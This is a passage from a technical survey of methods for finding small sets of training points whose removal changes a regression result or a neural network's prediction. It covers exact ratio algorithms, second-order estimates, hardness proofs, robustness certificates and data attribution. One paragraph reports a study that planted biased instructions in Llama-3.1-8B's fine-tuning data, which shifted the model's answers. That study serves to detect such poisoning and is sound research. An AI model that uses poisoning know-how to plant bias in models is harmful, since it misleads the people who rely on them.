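The last term is the same for every set, so the difference is largest for the k points with the highest values of wᵢ + ηcᵢ, which a single sort finds. The term ηcᵢ accounts for the curvature lost when point i is removed. Losing curvature means the remaining data constrain the slope less, and this counts for more when the rise already achievable is larger.

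The algorithm uses the rise from each round as the number to beat in the next:

1. Start with η = 0.
2. Give every point the score wᵢ + ηcᵢ and select the k points with the highest scores.
3. Compute W/G for this set and make it the new η.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set stops changing.

With η = 0, the scores equal the wᵢ, which rank the points in the same order as their influence scores. The first round is therefore one-shot greedy selection of k points. Later rounds reselect all k points, so a point selected early can drop out.

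On the second worked example with k = 2, the scores develop like this:

| Point | Round 1, η = 0 | Round 2, η = 1.667 | Round 3, η = 2.667 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −7) | 6 | 7.667 | 8.667 |
| (2, −4), each copy | 4 | 10.667 | 14.667 |
| (1, 6), each copy | −7 | −5.333 | −4.333 |

In round 1, the algorithm selects (1, −7) and one copy of (2, −4), for a rise of 1.667. In round 2, both copies of (2, −4) rank above (1, −7) because each removes four times as much curvature. The algorithm selects both copies, which increases the rise to 2.667. It selects the same pair in round 3, so the search ends.

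The last round also proves that no pair does better, a guarantee that adaptive selection doesn't provide. The two highest scores add up to 29.333, and ηT is 2.667 × 11, which is also 29.333. The largest possible value of W − ηG is therefore zero, but any pair with a rise above 2.667 would make it positive.

The same reasoning shows why the algorithm can't stop before it reaches the optimum. If any set beats the current η, then the maximum of W − ηG is positive, and the set that attains it also beats η. The ratio therefore increases in every round until it reaches the optimum, which must happen eventually because there are only finitely many sets. If the starting value is too high, the first round lowers η to a rise that some set achieves, and η increases from there.

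Across Konrad and Kuschnig's large grid of simulated problems, the method took a median of three rounds and never more than six. In a test with 100 million points, even a starting value of 10¹⁸ added only one round. In theory, it could take as many rounds as there are distinct ratios, but that bound is useless when there are trillions of sets.

Adaptive selection needs one round for every point it removes, whereas the ratio method needs about the same few rounds whether k is 10 or 100,000. The ratio method removed 100,000 points out of a million in less than 200 milliseconds on a single processor thread. In the same time, an implementation of adaptive selection could remove 50 points out of 10,000.

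The method selects exactly k points. An analyst who wants at most k can run it for every size up to k and keep the best result. Each run starts from the ratio reached in the run for the previous size.

### What the guarantee covers

Konrad and Kuschnig checked the proof by simulating datasets of up to 50 points, with up to three deletions, and comparing the method's set with the best one found by searching every possible set. The designs included heavy-tailed data, mixtures of populations and deliberate masking, and each design had more than 10,000 replications. The method found the best set every time, while greedy selection sometimes missed it.

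The guarantee applies to one coefficient at a time and to predictions that are a fixed multiple of that coefficient. One application uses 5,749 rated sentence pairs to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning from a single number, the similarity of their representations in a language model. For two near-identical headlines about Mitt Romney's choice of running mate, the prediction is 0.81 on a scale that ends at 1. Pushing it above 1 requires at least 2,545 deletions, or 44 per cent of the data. Each prediction is the slope times the test pair's input, so the same training pairs are the most influential for every test pair whose input is positive.

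Most regressions have more than one coefficient, if only because they include an intercept. A standard technique called residualising reduces such a regression to a line through the origin. It removes from both the output and the input of interest whatever the other inputs can predict, then regresses what is left of the output on what is left of the input. On the full data, this gives the input of interest the same coefficient as the original regression.

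However, the ratio method keeps the residualised inputs fixed after a deletion, whereas a full refit would residualise again using only the remaining points. The method therefore finds the best set for a slightly different objective from the removal effect A(S).

In a very small dataset, the difference between the ratio and a full refit can change which points are selected. In the first five-point example, x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the target is the slope. For the deletion of x = 2, the ratio predicts a rise of 2/6 = 0.333, but refitting the line with its intercept gives 0.5. With k = 2, the ratio method selects x = 2 and x = −1, and a full refit without them raises the slope by 0.557. Removing x = 2 and x = 1 raises it by 0.7. Adaptive greedy selection with full refits finds this pair, so it does better here than the exact ratio method.

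When the only other coefficient is an intercept, the corrections that the fixed version leaves out are roughly k/(n − k) of the terms they adjust. They hardly matter when ten points are deleted from several thousand, but they clearly matter when one or two are deleted from five. Refitting the full regression without the selected set avoids this uncertainty. Konrad and Kuschnig derived an exact formula for several coefficients in 2025, but it involves the inverse of a matrix instead of a single denominator, so Dinkelbach's method doesn't apply to it directly. Their paper still used adaptive selection to find its sets.

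The 2026 paper also allows residualising with a flexible model, such as boosted decision trees, but the guarantee is then weaker. If the model is accurate and stable enough, the size of the largest effect approaches the value from perfect residualising. Recovering the same set also requires a clear gap between the best set and the runner-up. Konrad and Kuschnig tested this in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 points, including two planted groups of three influential points. The estimated effects were accurate throughout. The sets were accurate at sizes three and six, where they coincided with the planted groups, but much less accurate at sizes where the last points added had little influence.

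The method only works for targets that are a linear function of one coefficient. It doesn't cover statistical significance, because the standard error changes in a more complicated way than the coefficient. It also doesn't cover logistic regression or neural networks. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest that a local approximation by a ratio might work for these models, but they don't develop one.

### Greedy and exact sets on real data

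The exact method makes it possible to measure how far adaptive selection falls short of the optimum in practice. Konrad and Kuschnig did this for seven randomised trials of microcredit, the smallest with 961 households. For each trial, they computed the largest possible increase and decrease in the estimated effect for increasing values of k, and ran greedy selection for comparison.

The best sets were often not nested. Greedy selection still usually came close to the largest possible change, even when it picked noticeably different households from those in the best set.

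In the Mongolia trial, the best set for increasing the estimated effect often dropped points it had contained at the previous size, but the greedy curve stayed close to the optimal one. For decreases, the best set changed substantially and permanently at a single size. Greedy selection had already selected other households and kept them, and its gap from the optimum widened as k grew.

The difference between the two directions fits the second worked example. If the best set drops a point but soon includes it again as the set grows, the greedy search is only temporarily behind. In Mongolia, the decreasing search had chosen points that were no longer in the best sets, and it made every later choice with those points already in its set.

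The same pattern appeared in 30 other datasets, which ranged from 12 to nearly 54,000 points and included wine ratings, house prices and diamonds. Greedy selection usually came close to the optimal effect, though its sets often differed from the optimal ones, and most departures from nesting were brief. The persistent failure in Mongolia was the exception. Adaptive selection is therefore usually good enough for estimating how far a coefficient can move, but less reliable for identifying which points are responsible.

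### Missing the best set without missing the conclusion

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* found no realistic dataset where adaptive selection with exact scores fails. This seems to conflict with these results because the two papers define failure differently.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* counts a method as successful if it finds any set of less than 1 per cent of the data that reverses the conclusion. The paper argues that learning that three points out of 10,000 can overturn a result will worry an analyst about as much as learning that two can. Konrad and Kuschnig instead require the set with the largest effect at each size, so they count any set with a smaller effect as a failure.

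In the second worked example, adaptive selection finds a smallest set that reverses the slope's sign but misses the pair with the largest effect. No single deletion makes the slope positive. The greedy pair raises it from −1 to 0.667 and the best pair raises it to 1.667, so either pair reverses the sign. If the analyst's threshold had been a slope of 1 instead of 0, adaptive selection would have needed a third deletion and overstated how robust the result is. A suboptimal set causes this error only when the threshold falls between the greedy effect and the best one.

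In all seven microcredit trials, removing 15 households or fewer can reverse the sign of the estimated effect, but the curves for the trials cover the full range of k, the number of deletions. A greedy search that finds worse sets than other methods at large k can still have found a small set that reverses the sign.

So the two findings are compatible, but the second doesn't prove that adaptive selection is safe for testing conclusions. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* constructs a dataset where it fails even by the more lenient standard. A thousand points share the input x = 0 and have random outputs. Ten more lie in a very tight clump near x = −1 and produce a slope of about 5. The ten mask one another so well that the ordinary points have larger individual effects, so the search removes ordinary points and never removes any from the clump.

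That dataset is artificial because the clump is so tight that its members are practically copies, and because removing it leaves all the inputs equal, so the slope has no definite value (the paper counts it as zero). But real data contain duplicated records, and repeated measurements of the same person or place can be nearly identical. Checking for duplicates before running a greedy search is quick, and one can then treat each cluster as a single unit to remove.

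When the clump is looser, adaptive selection can succeed or fail depending on which score it uses. In a similar construction where the ten points are slightly more spread out, it succeeds with exact scores but fails at the last step with influence scores. After it removes nine of the ten, the remaining point is an extreme outlier whose influence score is close to zero, even though that point alone now determines the slope.

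### Second-order estimates for other models

Most models have no convenient ratio. A more general remedy is to keep using a formula for the effect of a set, but one that includes the interactions between its members. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) derives such a formula for models with a smooth loss.

The second-order version adds a correction to the straight-line extrapolation behind influence scores. The parameters' path bends as the weights fall, because the removed points take their own curvature with them. Write Hᵢ for the Hessian of point i's own loss, with gⱼ and H as before. For a set that makes up a small share of the data, the estimate is

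A(S) ≈ Σ vᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ, with bᵢⱼ = (1/n²) ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ Hᵢ H⁻¹ gⱼ

The first sum adds the ordinary influence scores. The second runs over all pairs of points in the set, including each point paired with itself. Each term in the second sum combines the curvature that point i removes with the shift that point j causes. The derivation assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small. They are zero for squared error, and Basu and colleagues found the assumption reasonable for their classifiers.

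For a known set, the extra sum is cheap. It takes one more product of a Hessian with a vector than the first-order estimate does. Searching for the best set is harder, because sorting no longer works when the value of a point depends on its companions. Let zᵢ be 1 if the set contains point i and 0 otherwise. The search then becomes a quadratic program:

maximise Σ vᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, with at most k of the zᵢ equal to 1

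With 20,000 training points, there are 400 million values of bᵢⱼ, although one can store them as the product of two much smaller matrices. To simplify the problem, Basu and colleagues allow fractional values of zᵢ and limit the sum of their absolute values instead of the number of selected points. They then improve the values step by step, bringing them back within the limit after each step. The objective can have several local peaks, so this procedure may not find the highest one. The analyst also has to convert the fractional values back into a set.

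Greedy search on the quadratic estimate has no general guarantee either. The classical guarantee for greedy methods requires diminishing returns, meaning that a point adds less as the set grows, but masked points add more. In the second worked example, removing one copy of (2, −4) raises the slope by 0.571, and then removing the other raises it by another 2.095. Hu and colleagues show that the quadratic estimate generally lacks diminishing returns too.

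### How much the second-order term recovers

Tightly clustered points are the hardest case for the second-order estimate. Suppose a set consists of c copies of a point with leverage h in a linear regression. Removing the set changes the prediction by the sum of the copies' influence scores times 1/(1 − ch), but the second-order estimate multiplies the sum by 1 + ch. The estimate therefore captures mild masking well but not severe masking. When the combined leverage ch is 0.1, the two factors are 1.11 and 1.1, but when it is 0.9, they are 10 and 1.9.

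On the second worked example, the formula above gives 1.322 for the greedy pair and 1.256 for the two copies, so it still ranks the wrong pair higher. The original version by Basu and colleagues ranks them correctly, at 1.653 and 1.873, though the true effect of removing the copies is 2.667. Their version multiplies the first sum by (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)² and the second by 1/(1 − p)², where p is the share of the data removed. In effect, it starts from the assumption that removing a group reduces curvature in proportion to the group's size, then corrects for the difference. The correction is large here because the two copies are 40 per cent of the points but account for 73 per cent of the curvature.

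This advantage disappears when the set is a small part of the training data, as it usually is. For ten points out of 10,000, both factors are almost exactly 1, so the two versions agree.

Basu and colleagues tested the estimate on logistic regression, using simulated data and images of handwritten digits. They removed groups of between 1.6 and 60 per cent of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the results with the estimates. The second-order term made little difference for small random groups but helped a lot for large ones. With half the digit images removed at random, it improved the correlation with the true effects by more than 55 per cent. For groups of images from the same class, it improved the correlation by at least 15 per cent at every group size. This last result matters most for finding influential sets, because masking occurs among similar points.

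Their evidence on the search itself is weaker. On a simulated dataset of 20,000 points, the quadratic program selected groups with a larger estimated effect than one-shot selection did. But they measured the effect with the same second-order estimate that the program maximises, rather than by retraining, so the program should do well on that measure. The groups also contained 10 to 30 per cent of the data, far more than the few points analysts usually worry about, and they did not compare the program with adaptive selection.

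The term from Basu and colleagues did less well in a later test by Heo and colleagues, where adding it to the influence scores gave unstable results. The test removed groups of deliberately similar examples and retrained the model, for six combinations of dataset and model ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. The target function was the average loss on test data. Heo and colleagues' own second-order term, based on the curvature of that function, gave the highest rank correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than plain influence scores.

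The two corrections address different errors, so which one is better depends on the target. The term from Heo and colleagues suits a target that is nonlinear in the parameters, such as a test loss. That term is zero for a linear regression's prediction, which is linear in the parameters, so only the correction from Basu and colleagues can reduce the error there.

For a logistic regression or a similar model, the quadratic program is therefore most useful for finding a second candidate set. The analyst can refit the model once without the adaptive greedy set and once without the quadratic program's set, then keep the set whose removal changes the prediction more.

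## How hard is it to find the best set, or to prove that no small set exists?

Greedy methods can prove that a result is fragile, because refitting the model without the selected points confirms the change. They can never prove that a result is robust, because a set they never tried might still change it. (The ratio method for a single coefficient can do both, but only for that special case.)

Removing each set of the relevant size in turn and refitting the model each time could prove robustness, but this is rarely feasible. Complexity theory gives some idea of when a faster method can exist.

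### NP-hardness

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Finding k points whose removal flips a regression coefficient is in NP because checking a proposed set takes one refit. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for one would give fast methods for thousands of others. Most experts think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow doubts that a proof will come soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

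Price, Silwal and Zhou (2022), in *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization*, study robust regression, a problem closely related to the search for influential sets. The task is to ignore up to k data points so that a linear model fits the rest as closely as possible. They show that the problem is NP-hard even if the algorithm may ignore several times as many points as the best solution does and its error may exceed the smallest possible error by any factor.

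The proof uses systems of linear equations. It is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from one in which only a small fraction can. If nearly all can hold, ignoring the few others leaves a fit with zero error. A method guaranteed to come within some factor of the lowest possible error would have to find such a fit, because any multiple of zero is zero, and so it would distinguish the two kinds of system.

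Hu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that finding the most influential set is hard too, but they describe robust regression as a variant in which the target function depends on the removed set. The goal in robust regression is to remove points so that the rest are consistent with each other. The points that remain after removing a most influential set may fit badly, so a hardness result for one problem doesn't automatically apply to the other.

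Price and colleagues also derive a lower bound of about n^(k/2) steps on the running time. They assume a conjecture that finding the lightest group of k mutually connected nodes in a network with weighted links takes about as long as trying every group. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, have since refuted a closely related conjecture, about groups whose weights add up to zero, with an algorithm discovered by the AI model Claude. The n^(k/2) bound therefore has weak support. The new savings are tiny, though. For shortest paths in a network, for example, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995, so a slightly weaker conjecture might still support nearly the same bound. The NP-hardness proof doesn't use the conjecture.

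### A lower bound that lost its support

The NP-hardness proof uses systems of equations with many unknowns, so it has little bearing on the many regressions that have only a few features. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, ask how many points one must remove to bring a chosen coefficient to zero. They also allow partial removal, which lowers a point's weight without deleting it.

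Trying every set would take about 2ⁿ refits. One exact algorithm takes n^O(d³) steps for n points and d features, where O(d³) stands for at most a constant times d³. With d fixed, this is a fixed power of n. The algorithm is faster because, once the other coefficients and one further direction are fixed, sorting the points gives the best weights. Only about n^O(d) of the n! possible orderings can occur, and the algorithm can list them. It is still far too slow to use. With three features, 1,000 points and a constant of 1, it would need 10⁸¹ steps.

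Moitra and Rohatgi also prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve the problem exactly in n^o(d) steps, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. The hypothesis states that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with true-or-false variables, takes at least 2^(cm) steps for m variables and some constant c above zero. Even under the hypothesis, the two results leave open whether the best possible exponent grows like d, like d³, or at some rate in between.

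The proof turns a system of equations into a regression. Each equation becomes a data point, and its right-hand side serves both as the output and as an extra feature. The model fits this data perfectly with a coefficient of 1 on the extra feature and 0 on the others. The extra feature's coefficient can fall to zero only if the other features fit all the remaining points perfectly, which means the corresponding equations can all hold at once. The smallest number of deletions therefore equals the smallest number of equations one has to remove so that the rest can all hold. Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote showed in 2009 that finding this number takes n^Ω(d) steps if the hypothesis holds.

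In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic then released its own refutation. According to Fortnow's account on Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any constant c > 0 the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

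Moitra and Rohatgi's lower bound has therefore lost its support, although it may still be true. Fortnow makes the same point about all the results that assumed the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't provide a faster way to find influential sets. Moitra and Rohatgi's proof translates 3-SAT problems into regressions, so a fast method for the regressions would solve 3-SAT quickly, but the proof doesn't show how to use a fast method for 3-SAT to solve the regressions.

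The translation itself still works, and we can apply it to the hard systems of equations that Price and colleagues use. If the number of features can grow with the data, it is then NP-hard to tell whether removing a tiny share of the points can bring the coefficient to zero or whether most of them must be removed. This argument doesn't need the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But in these regressions, the deletions leave several equally good fits, and Moitra and Rohatgi count the coefficient as zero if it is zero in any of those fits. The removal effect A(S) requires a single retrained value, so the argument doesn't settle how hard it is to find the set with the largest A(S).

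### Diminishing returns

A problem can be hard to solve exactly and still have a good approximate method. Greedy selection has a famous guarantee of this kind, which Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978. It applies to a function F of sets if adding a point never lowers F and if F is submodular, the formal name for diminishing returns. Submodularity means that for any set S₁ inside a larger set S₂, and any point i outside S₂,

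F(S₁ ∪ {i}) − F(S₁) ≥ F(S₂ ∪ {i}) − F(S₂)

Greedy selection of k points then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. Adding the whole best set would close the gap to the best value, so with diminishing returns, at least one of its k points must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. Each round therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous gap. After k rounds, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

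For k = 2, the guarantee is 75 per cent of the best possible effect. In the example with the points (1, −7), (2, −4) and (1, 6), adaptive selection raised the slope by 1.667, which is 62.5 per cent of the 2.667 achieved by removing the best pair. The removal effect is therefore not submodular in this example.

Masking can make the shortfall much worse. Suppose two copies of a point each have a leverage of 0.49, so that removing both has 51 times the effect of removing one. If an unrelated point has a slightly larger effect than a single copy, adaptive selection with k = 2 removes that point and then one copy, which achieves about 4 per cent of the best possible effect. This share falls towards zero as the copies' leverages approach one half, so adaptive selection cannot guarantee any fixed percentage of the best effect for all regressions.

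Hu and colleagues ask how often the second-order estimate is submodular, meaning that a point's contribution never increases as the set grows. The estimate adds up the influence scores vᵢ and the interaction terms bᵢⱼ, so it is submodular only if bᵢⱼ + bⱼᵢ is zero or negative for every pair. They assume that the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives each pair an even chance of meeting this condition. For even n, the points can be split into n/2 separate pairs, so the probability that every pair meets the condition is at most (1/2)^(n/2). For 100 points, that is less than one in a quadrillion.

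Real residuals are not quite independent, since in a regression with an intercept they add up to zero. The argument also concerns an approximation of the removal effect, not the effect itself. More importantly, a single bad pair breaks submodularity but may not harm the search. In the microcredit trials, greedy selection usually came close to the best effect, even though it had no guarantee of doing so.

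### Searching with linear programs and solvers

Moitra and Rohatgi's NetApprox avoids choosing points one at a time. A coefficient is zero after a removal if the other coefficients, λ, and the points' weights, wᵢ, satisfy

Σ wᵢ xᵢ rᵢ(λ) = 0

Here xᵢ contains all the features of point i, and rᵢ(λ) is its residual when the chosen coefficient is zero and the others equal λ. The goal is to keep as much total weight as possible. This is difficult because the unknown weights multiply residuals that depend on λ, which is also unknown. If λ is fixed, only the weights are unknown, and the task becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

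NetApprox tries a finite grid of values for λ, solves a linear program for each, and keeps the solution that removes the least weight. This always gives an upper limit on the smallest removal. Moitra and Rohatgi prove that the limit is also close to the true value if the data points don't crowd too closely around any one plane. The grid grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice the method suits regressions with two or three features. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* gets a set of k points by taking those with the lowest weights, then deletes them completely and refits the model.

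In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) give the whole problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, instead of using the grid. One version of the problem allows fractional weights, and the other requires every weight to be 0 or 1. With unlimited time, Gurobi would solve both exactly.

The fractional version is often much more useful when time is limited. On a social-science dataset from Eubank and Fresh, solving it and rounding the weights produced a set of 28 points within seconds, while the version with whole deletions took more than 30 minutes to find a set of 187. In Freund and Hopkins's tests, starting the whole-deletion version from the rounded solution never improved the result.

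### Proving that no small set exists

A proof of robustness has to cover every set of a given size at once. For a regression, one can start by splitting the exact removal effect into the sum of the influence scores and a correction:

A(S) = Σ vᵢ − hₜₛ Hₛ (I − Hₛ)⁻¹ rₛ

Sorting the scores gives the largest possible sum for any k points. The correction is harder to maximise, but a generous limit on it is enough. If the leverages of the removed points add up to s, and s is below 1, the correction is at most

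‖hₜₛ‖ × ‖rₛ‖ × s/(1 − s)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Taking the k largest leverages, residuals and cross-leverages with the test point gives a limit that holds for every set of k points.

For example, take a line through the origin with a slope of −0.1, fitted to 1,000 points whose inputs are all 1 or −1 and whose residuals are no larger than 2. Each point has a leverage of 0.001 and an influence score of at most 0.002. For 47 deletions, the scores add up to at most 0.094 and the correction is at most 0.0046, so the slope can rise by no more than 0.0986 and no set of 47 points can bring it to zero. Deleting 48 points is enough if they all have the maximum score, although the scores alone would suggest that at least 50 deletions are necessary.

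*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses the same split with much tighter limits on the correction. Its algorithm, ACRE, computes an upper and a lower limit on the largest removal effect for every k. The effect can be measured on a coefficient or on the prediction for a new input. The limits are valid for any dataset, and the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of points. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the two limits nearly meet when the data come from a linear model with well-behaved inputs and noise, there are many more points than features, and k is not too large.

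ACRE gives poor limits when a regression has a 0-or-1 column for each category, such as each country or year. Deleting every point in a category leaves that category's coefficient undefined. In the formula, I − Hₛ then has no inverse, and the limit on the correction becomes infinite even if the coefficient of interest would barely change. A second algorithm, OHARE, treats these columns separately and builds its limit from smaller parts of the problem.

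One of their tests uses Martinez's study of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. The regression has 209 features, more than 200 of which represent categories. Moitra and Rohatgi had earlier certified smaller regressions on house values in 506 districts of Greater Boston by dividing the possible coefficients into regions and solving a linear program for each region.

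| Regression | Smallest set from greedy methods | Smallest set from NetApprox | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-lot zoning and house values, controlling for rooms and highway access | 8% | 8% | 4.4% |
| Large-lot zoning and house values, controlling for crime | 90% | 27% | 8% |
| Democracy and growth figures | 2.8% | not run | more than 0.7% |

Adaptive selection clearly fails on real data in the crime regression. Large-lot zoning is zero in 73 per cent of the districts, and the other 27 per cent all have low crime rates. NetApprox removes exactly those 27 per cent, while the greedy search removes nearly all the districts. This is consistent with the perfect record of adaptive selection in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, which only tested much smaller removals.

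For the growth figures, the smallest set that reverses the conclusion contains between 0.7 and 2.8 per cent of the data. Removing 0.5 per cent therefore can't reverse it. It is still unknown whether removing 1 per cent, the common threshold, could do so, because greedy selection found no set that small and the certificate doesn't exclude one. For many of the 14 regressions that Rubinstein and Hopkins examined, the proven minimum was within a factor of two or three of the smallest known set.

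Memory limits the size of the datasets these certificates can cover. The software stores three tables with an entry for every pair of points, and it handles about 30,000 points with less than 64 gigabytes of memory. For the 65,539 mouse brain cells, the tables alone would take about 100 gigabytes at standard precision. The proofs also rely on the exact formula for removing points from a least-squares fit, and logistic regression and neural networks have no such formula.

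## Do the methods work for neural networks?

Besides lacking an exact formula, neural networks break the removal effect A(S)'s assumption that retraining has one definite result. A network's loss has many low points, and the random starting weights and the order of the training examples affect which one training ends up near. Two runs on identical data therefore give different networks, whose predictions can differ even when no training points have been removed.

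The scores vary between runs too. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits under two orderings that differed only in the positions of the first two images of one class. The same image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

Computing exact leave-one-out effects is also impractical. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They could train a network on half of these images in 17 seconds on one GPU. Even at that speed, retraining once without each image would take almost ten days, and each result would come from a single noisy run.

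### Averaging over several networks

The usual solution is to define the removal effect as a difference between two averages:

A(S) = average of φ over networks trained without S − average of φ over networks trained on all the data

Hu and colleagues averaged over five networks in their MNIST experiment, where adaptive selection found better sets than one-shot selection. Averages over so few networks are noisy. If the target varies between runs with standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent averages of M networks has a standard error of σ√(2/M), which is 0.63σ for five networks and 0.14σ for a hundred. Using the same random seeds with and without S can reduce the noise, but only if the paired runs stay similar.

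Another solution is to remove the randomness. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, and deletes an example by giving its loss a weight of zero. Retraining then has only one possible result, and A(S) describes how this particular network would have turned out.

The two definitions can give different results, because removing a set of images might flip one network's prediction but leave the average prediction of new networks almost unchanged. Someone investigating a deployed model's mistake probably wants the effect on that one network. The average effect is more useful for deciding whether to clean a dataset before the next training run. An accurate method for single networks can serve both purposes, since the average effect can be found by averaging its results over many seeds, though this takes more computation.

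### Testing influence against training noise

An average effect can still leave out information that matters for a decision. Panda and colleagues describe two suspect training points. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 per cent. Deleting the second raises it by 1 per cent in one run out of ten and has no effect in the others. The average effects are equal, but someone who will retrain only once should delete the first, while someone who will retrain many times and keep the best network should delete the second.

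Their method, f-INE, therefore treats influence as a hypothesis test. It measures how easily an observer could tell, from the outcome of training, whether the training data had included S. The observer can make two errors: concluding that S was missing when it was present, with probability α, or the reverse, with probability β. If the outcomes with and without S follow normal distributions with the same spread, one number describes the whole trade-off between the errors:

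μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, and μ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. An observer who accepts a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would notice that a set is missing in 26 per cent of runs if μ = 1 and in 91 per cent if μ = 3. Panda and colleagues prove that the trade-off approaches this form when training consists of many similar steps, much as sums of many random numbers approach a normal distribution.

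Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings. f-INE estimates it from one training run, using a second network to cancel out shared trends. After each pass through the data, it compares the gradient of the test point's loss with the gradients of a random batch, once with S added to the batch and once without. The network trains on S throughout, so the result is a proxy for the effect of leaving S out.

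In the main language-model test, Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to the data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The top 20 per cent of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the Biden instructions, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, which averages similar gradient comparisons. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores varied 64 per cent less between training runs, relative to their size.

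The planted instructions clearly affected the model's answers. Negative answers were 40 per cent more common for Biden and 60 per cent more common for abortion than in a model fine-tuned on the clean data. But the researchers knew in advance which instructions were planted, and finding many of them does not show how much the answers would change after deleting the top-ranked instructions and fine-tuning again.

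### How few images have to go to flip a prediction?

Ilyas and colleagues made this kind of check on image classifiers in 2022. They learned their scores from retraining itself, by training 300,000 networks on different random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they recorded every network's margin, which is its output for the correct class minus its highest output for a wrong class. They then fitted a linear model, which they call a datamodel, to predict the margin from the list of training images that the network had seen:

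predicted margin = τ₀ + Σ τᵢ, summed over the training images i in the subset

A penalty on the weights τᵢ pushes many of them to zero. Removing the k images with the largest weights lowers the datamodel's predicted margin the most. Choosing those images is one-shot greedy selection with a different kind of score.

Because the weights come from random halves of the data, they can reflect some masking that leave-one-out effects miss. Suppose a prediction needs at least one of two identical images. Removing one from the full data doesn't change the prediction. But in a random half, the other copy is missing about half the time, so each copy gets a weight of about half the joint effect (ignoring the penalty), and the two weights add up to about the joint effect. This works less well for larger clusters. With ten identical images, the other nine are all missing in only about one random half in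 512, so the ten weights add up to about 2 per cent of the joint effect.

Ilyas and colleagues tested 300 random test images. For each one, they removed the highest-weighted training images in increasing numbers (10, 20, 40 and so on), retrained several networks each time, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. They added 20 per cent to that number to be safe and retrained again to check. For over 90 per cent of the test images, the networks then misclassified the image on average.

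For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5 per cent of the training set) was enough to flip the prediction, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as fewer than 200. A fifth of the test images needed fewer than 40 removals. The same search needed far more removals when guided by influence scores, by similarity between images, or by TracIn, which adds up gradient comparisons over the course of training. The best of these alternatives needed over 600 removals to flip the predictions for a fifth of the test images.

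These numbers are upper limits on the size of the smallest flipping set. The search ranked the images only once, so an adaptive search might find smaller sets. The results show that removing a small, well-chosen set of training images can change a neural network's prediction, as it can for the simpler text classifiers that Yang and colleagues studied.

The datamodels also predicted the size of the change well. For removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in five ways, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images. Pooling sets of such different sizes makes a high correlation easier to reach, but many of these sets targeted one prediction, which is a harder test than random removal.

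The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Training 300,000 networks takes about seven and a half days on a machine with eight GPUs, even with small images and very fast training code. One can reuse the networks for every test image, but training a large language model thousands of times would take far too much computation.

### TRAK: replacing the network with a simpler model

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed *TRAK* to reach similar accuracy with a handful of trained networks. Near the trained parameters, a network's output changes roughly linearly with the parameters, at rates given by the output's gradient. TRAK therefore treats each example's gradient as the example's inputs in a logistic regression. A gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK compresses it with a random projection. It then builds its scores from the one-step leave-one-out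 formula for logistic regression, which corrects for leverage, and averages them over the networks.

On CIFAR-10 and a language task, Park and colleagues found that TRAK could predict the results of retraining as well as datamodels that took 100 to 1,000 times longer to compute. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses where the remaining errors come from. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Replacing the network with a linear approximation adds a lot, but the resulting scores still separate highly influential points from unimportant ones. TRAK's compression step can spoil this separation if it keeps too few dimensions. The paper's proofs assume more training points than parameters, but most modern networks have more parameters than training points.

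TRAK did less well in the test by Heo and colleagues on groups of similar examples. Each group consisted of a random training example and its nearest neighbours, measured by the model's outputs, and had 400 examples in most of the tests. TRAK predicted the change in test loss from removing a group about as well as ordinary influence scores did, and on the harder combinations of data and model those scores had almost no correlation with the actual changes.

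### Differentiating through the training run

Most fast methods approximate how the final network depends on its training data. MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, by working backwards through every step of training. For plain gradient descent with learning rate ηₜ, one step is

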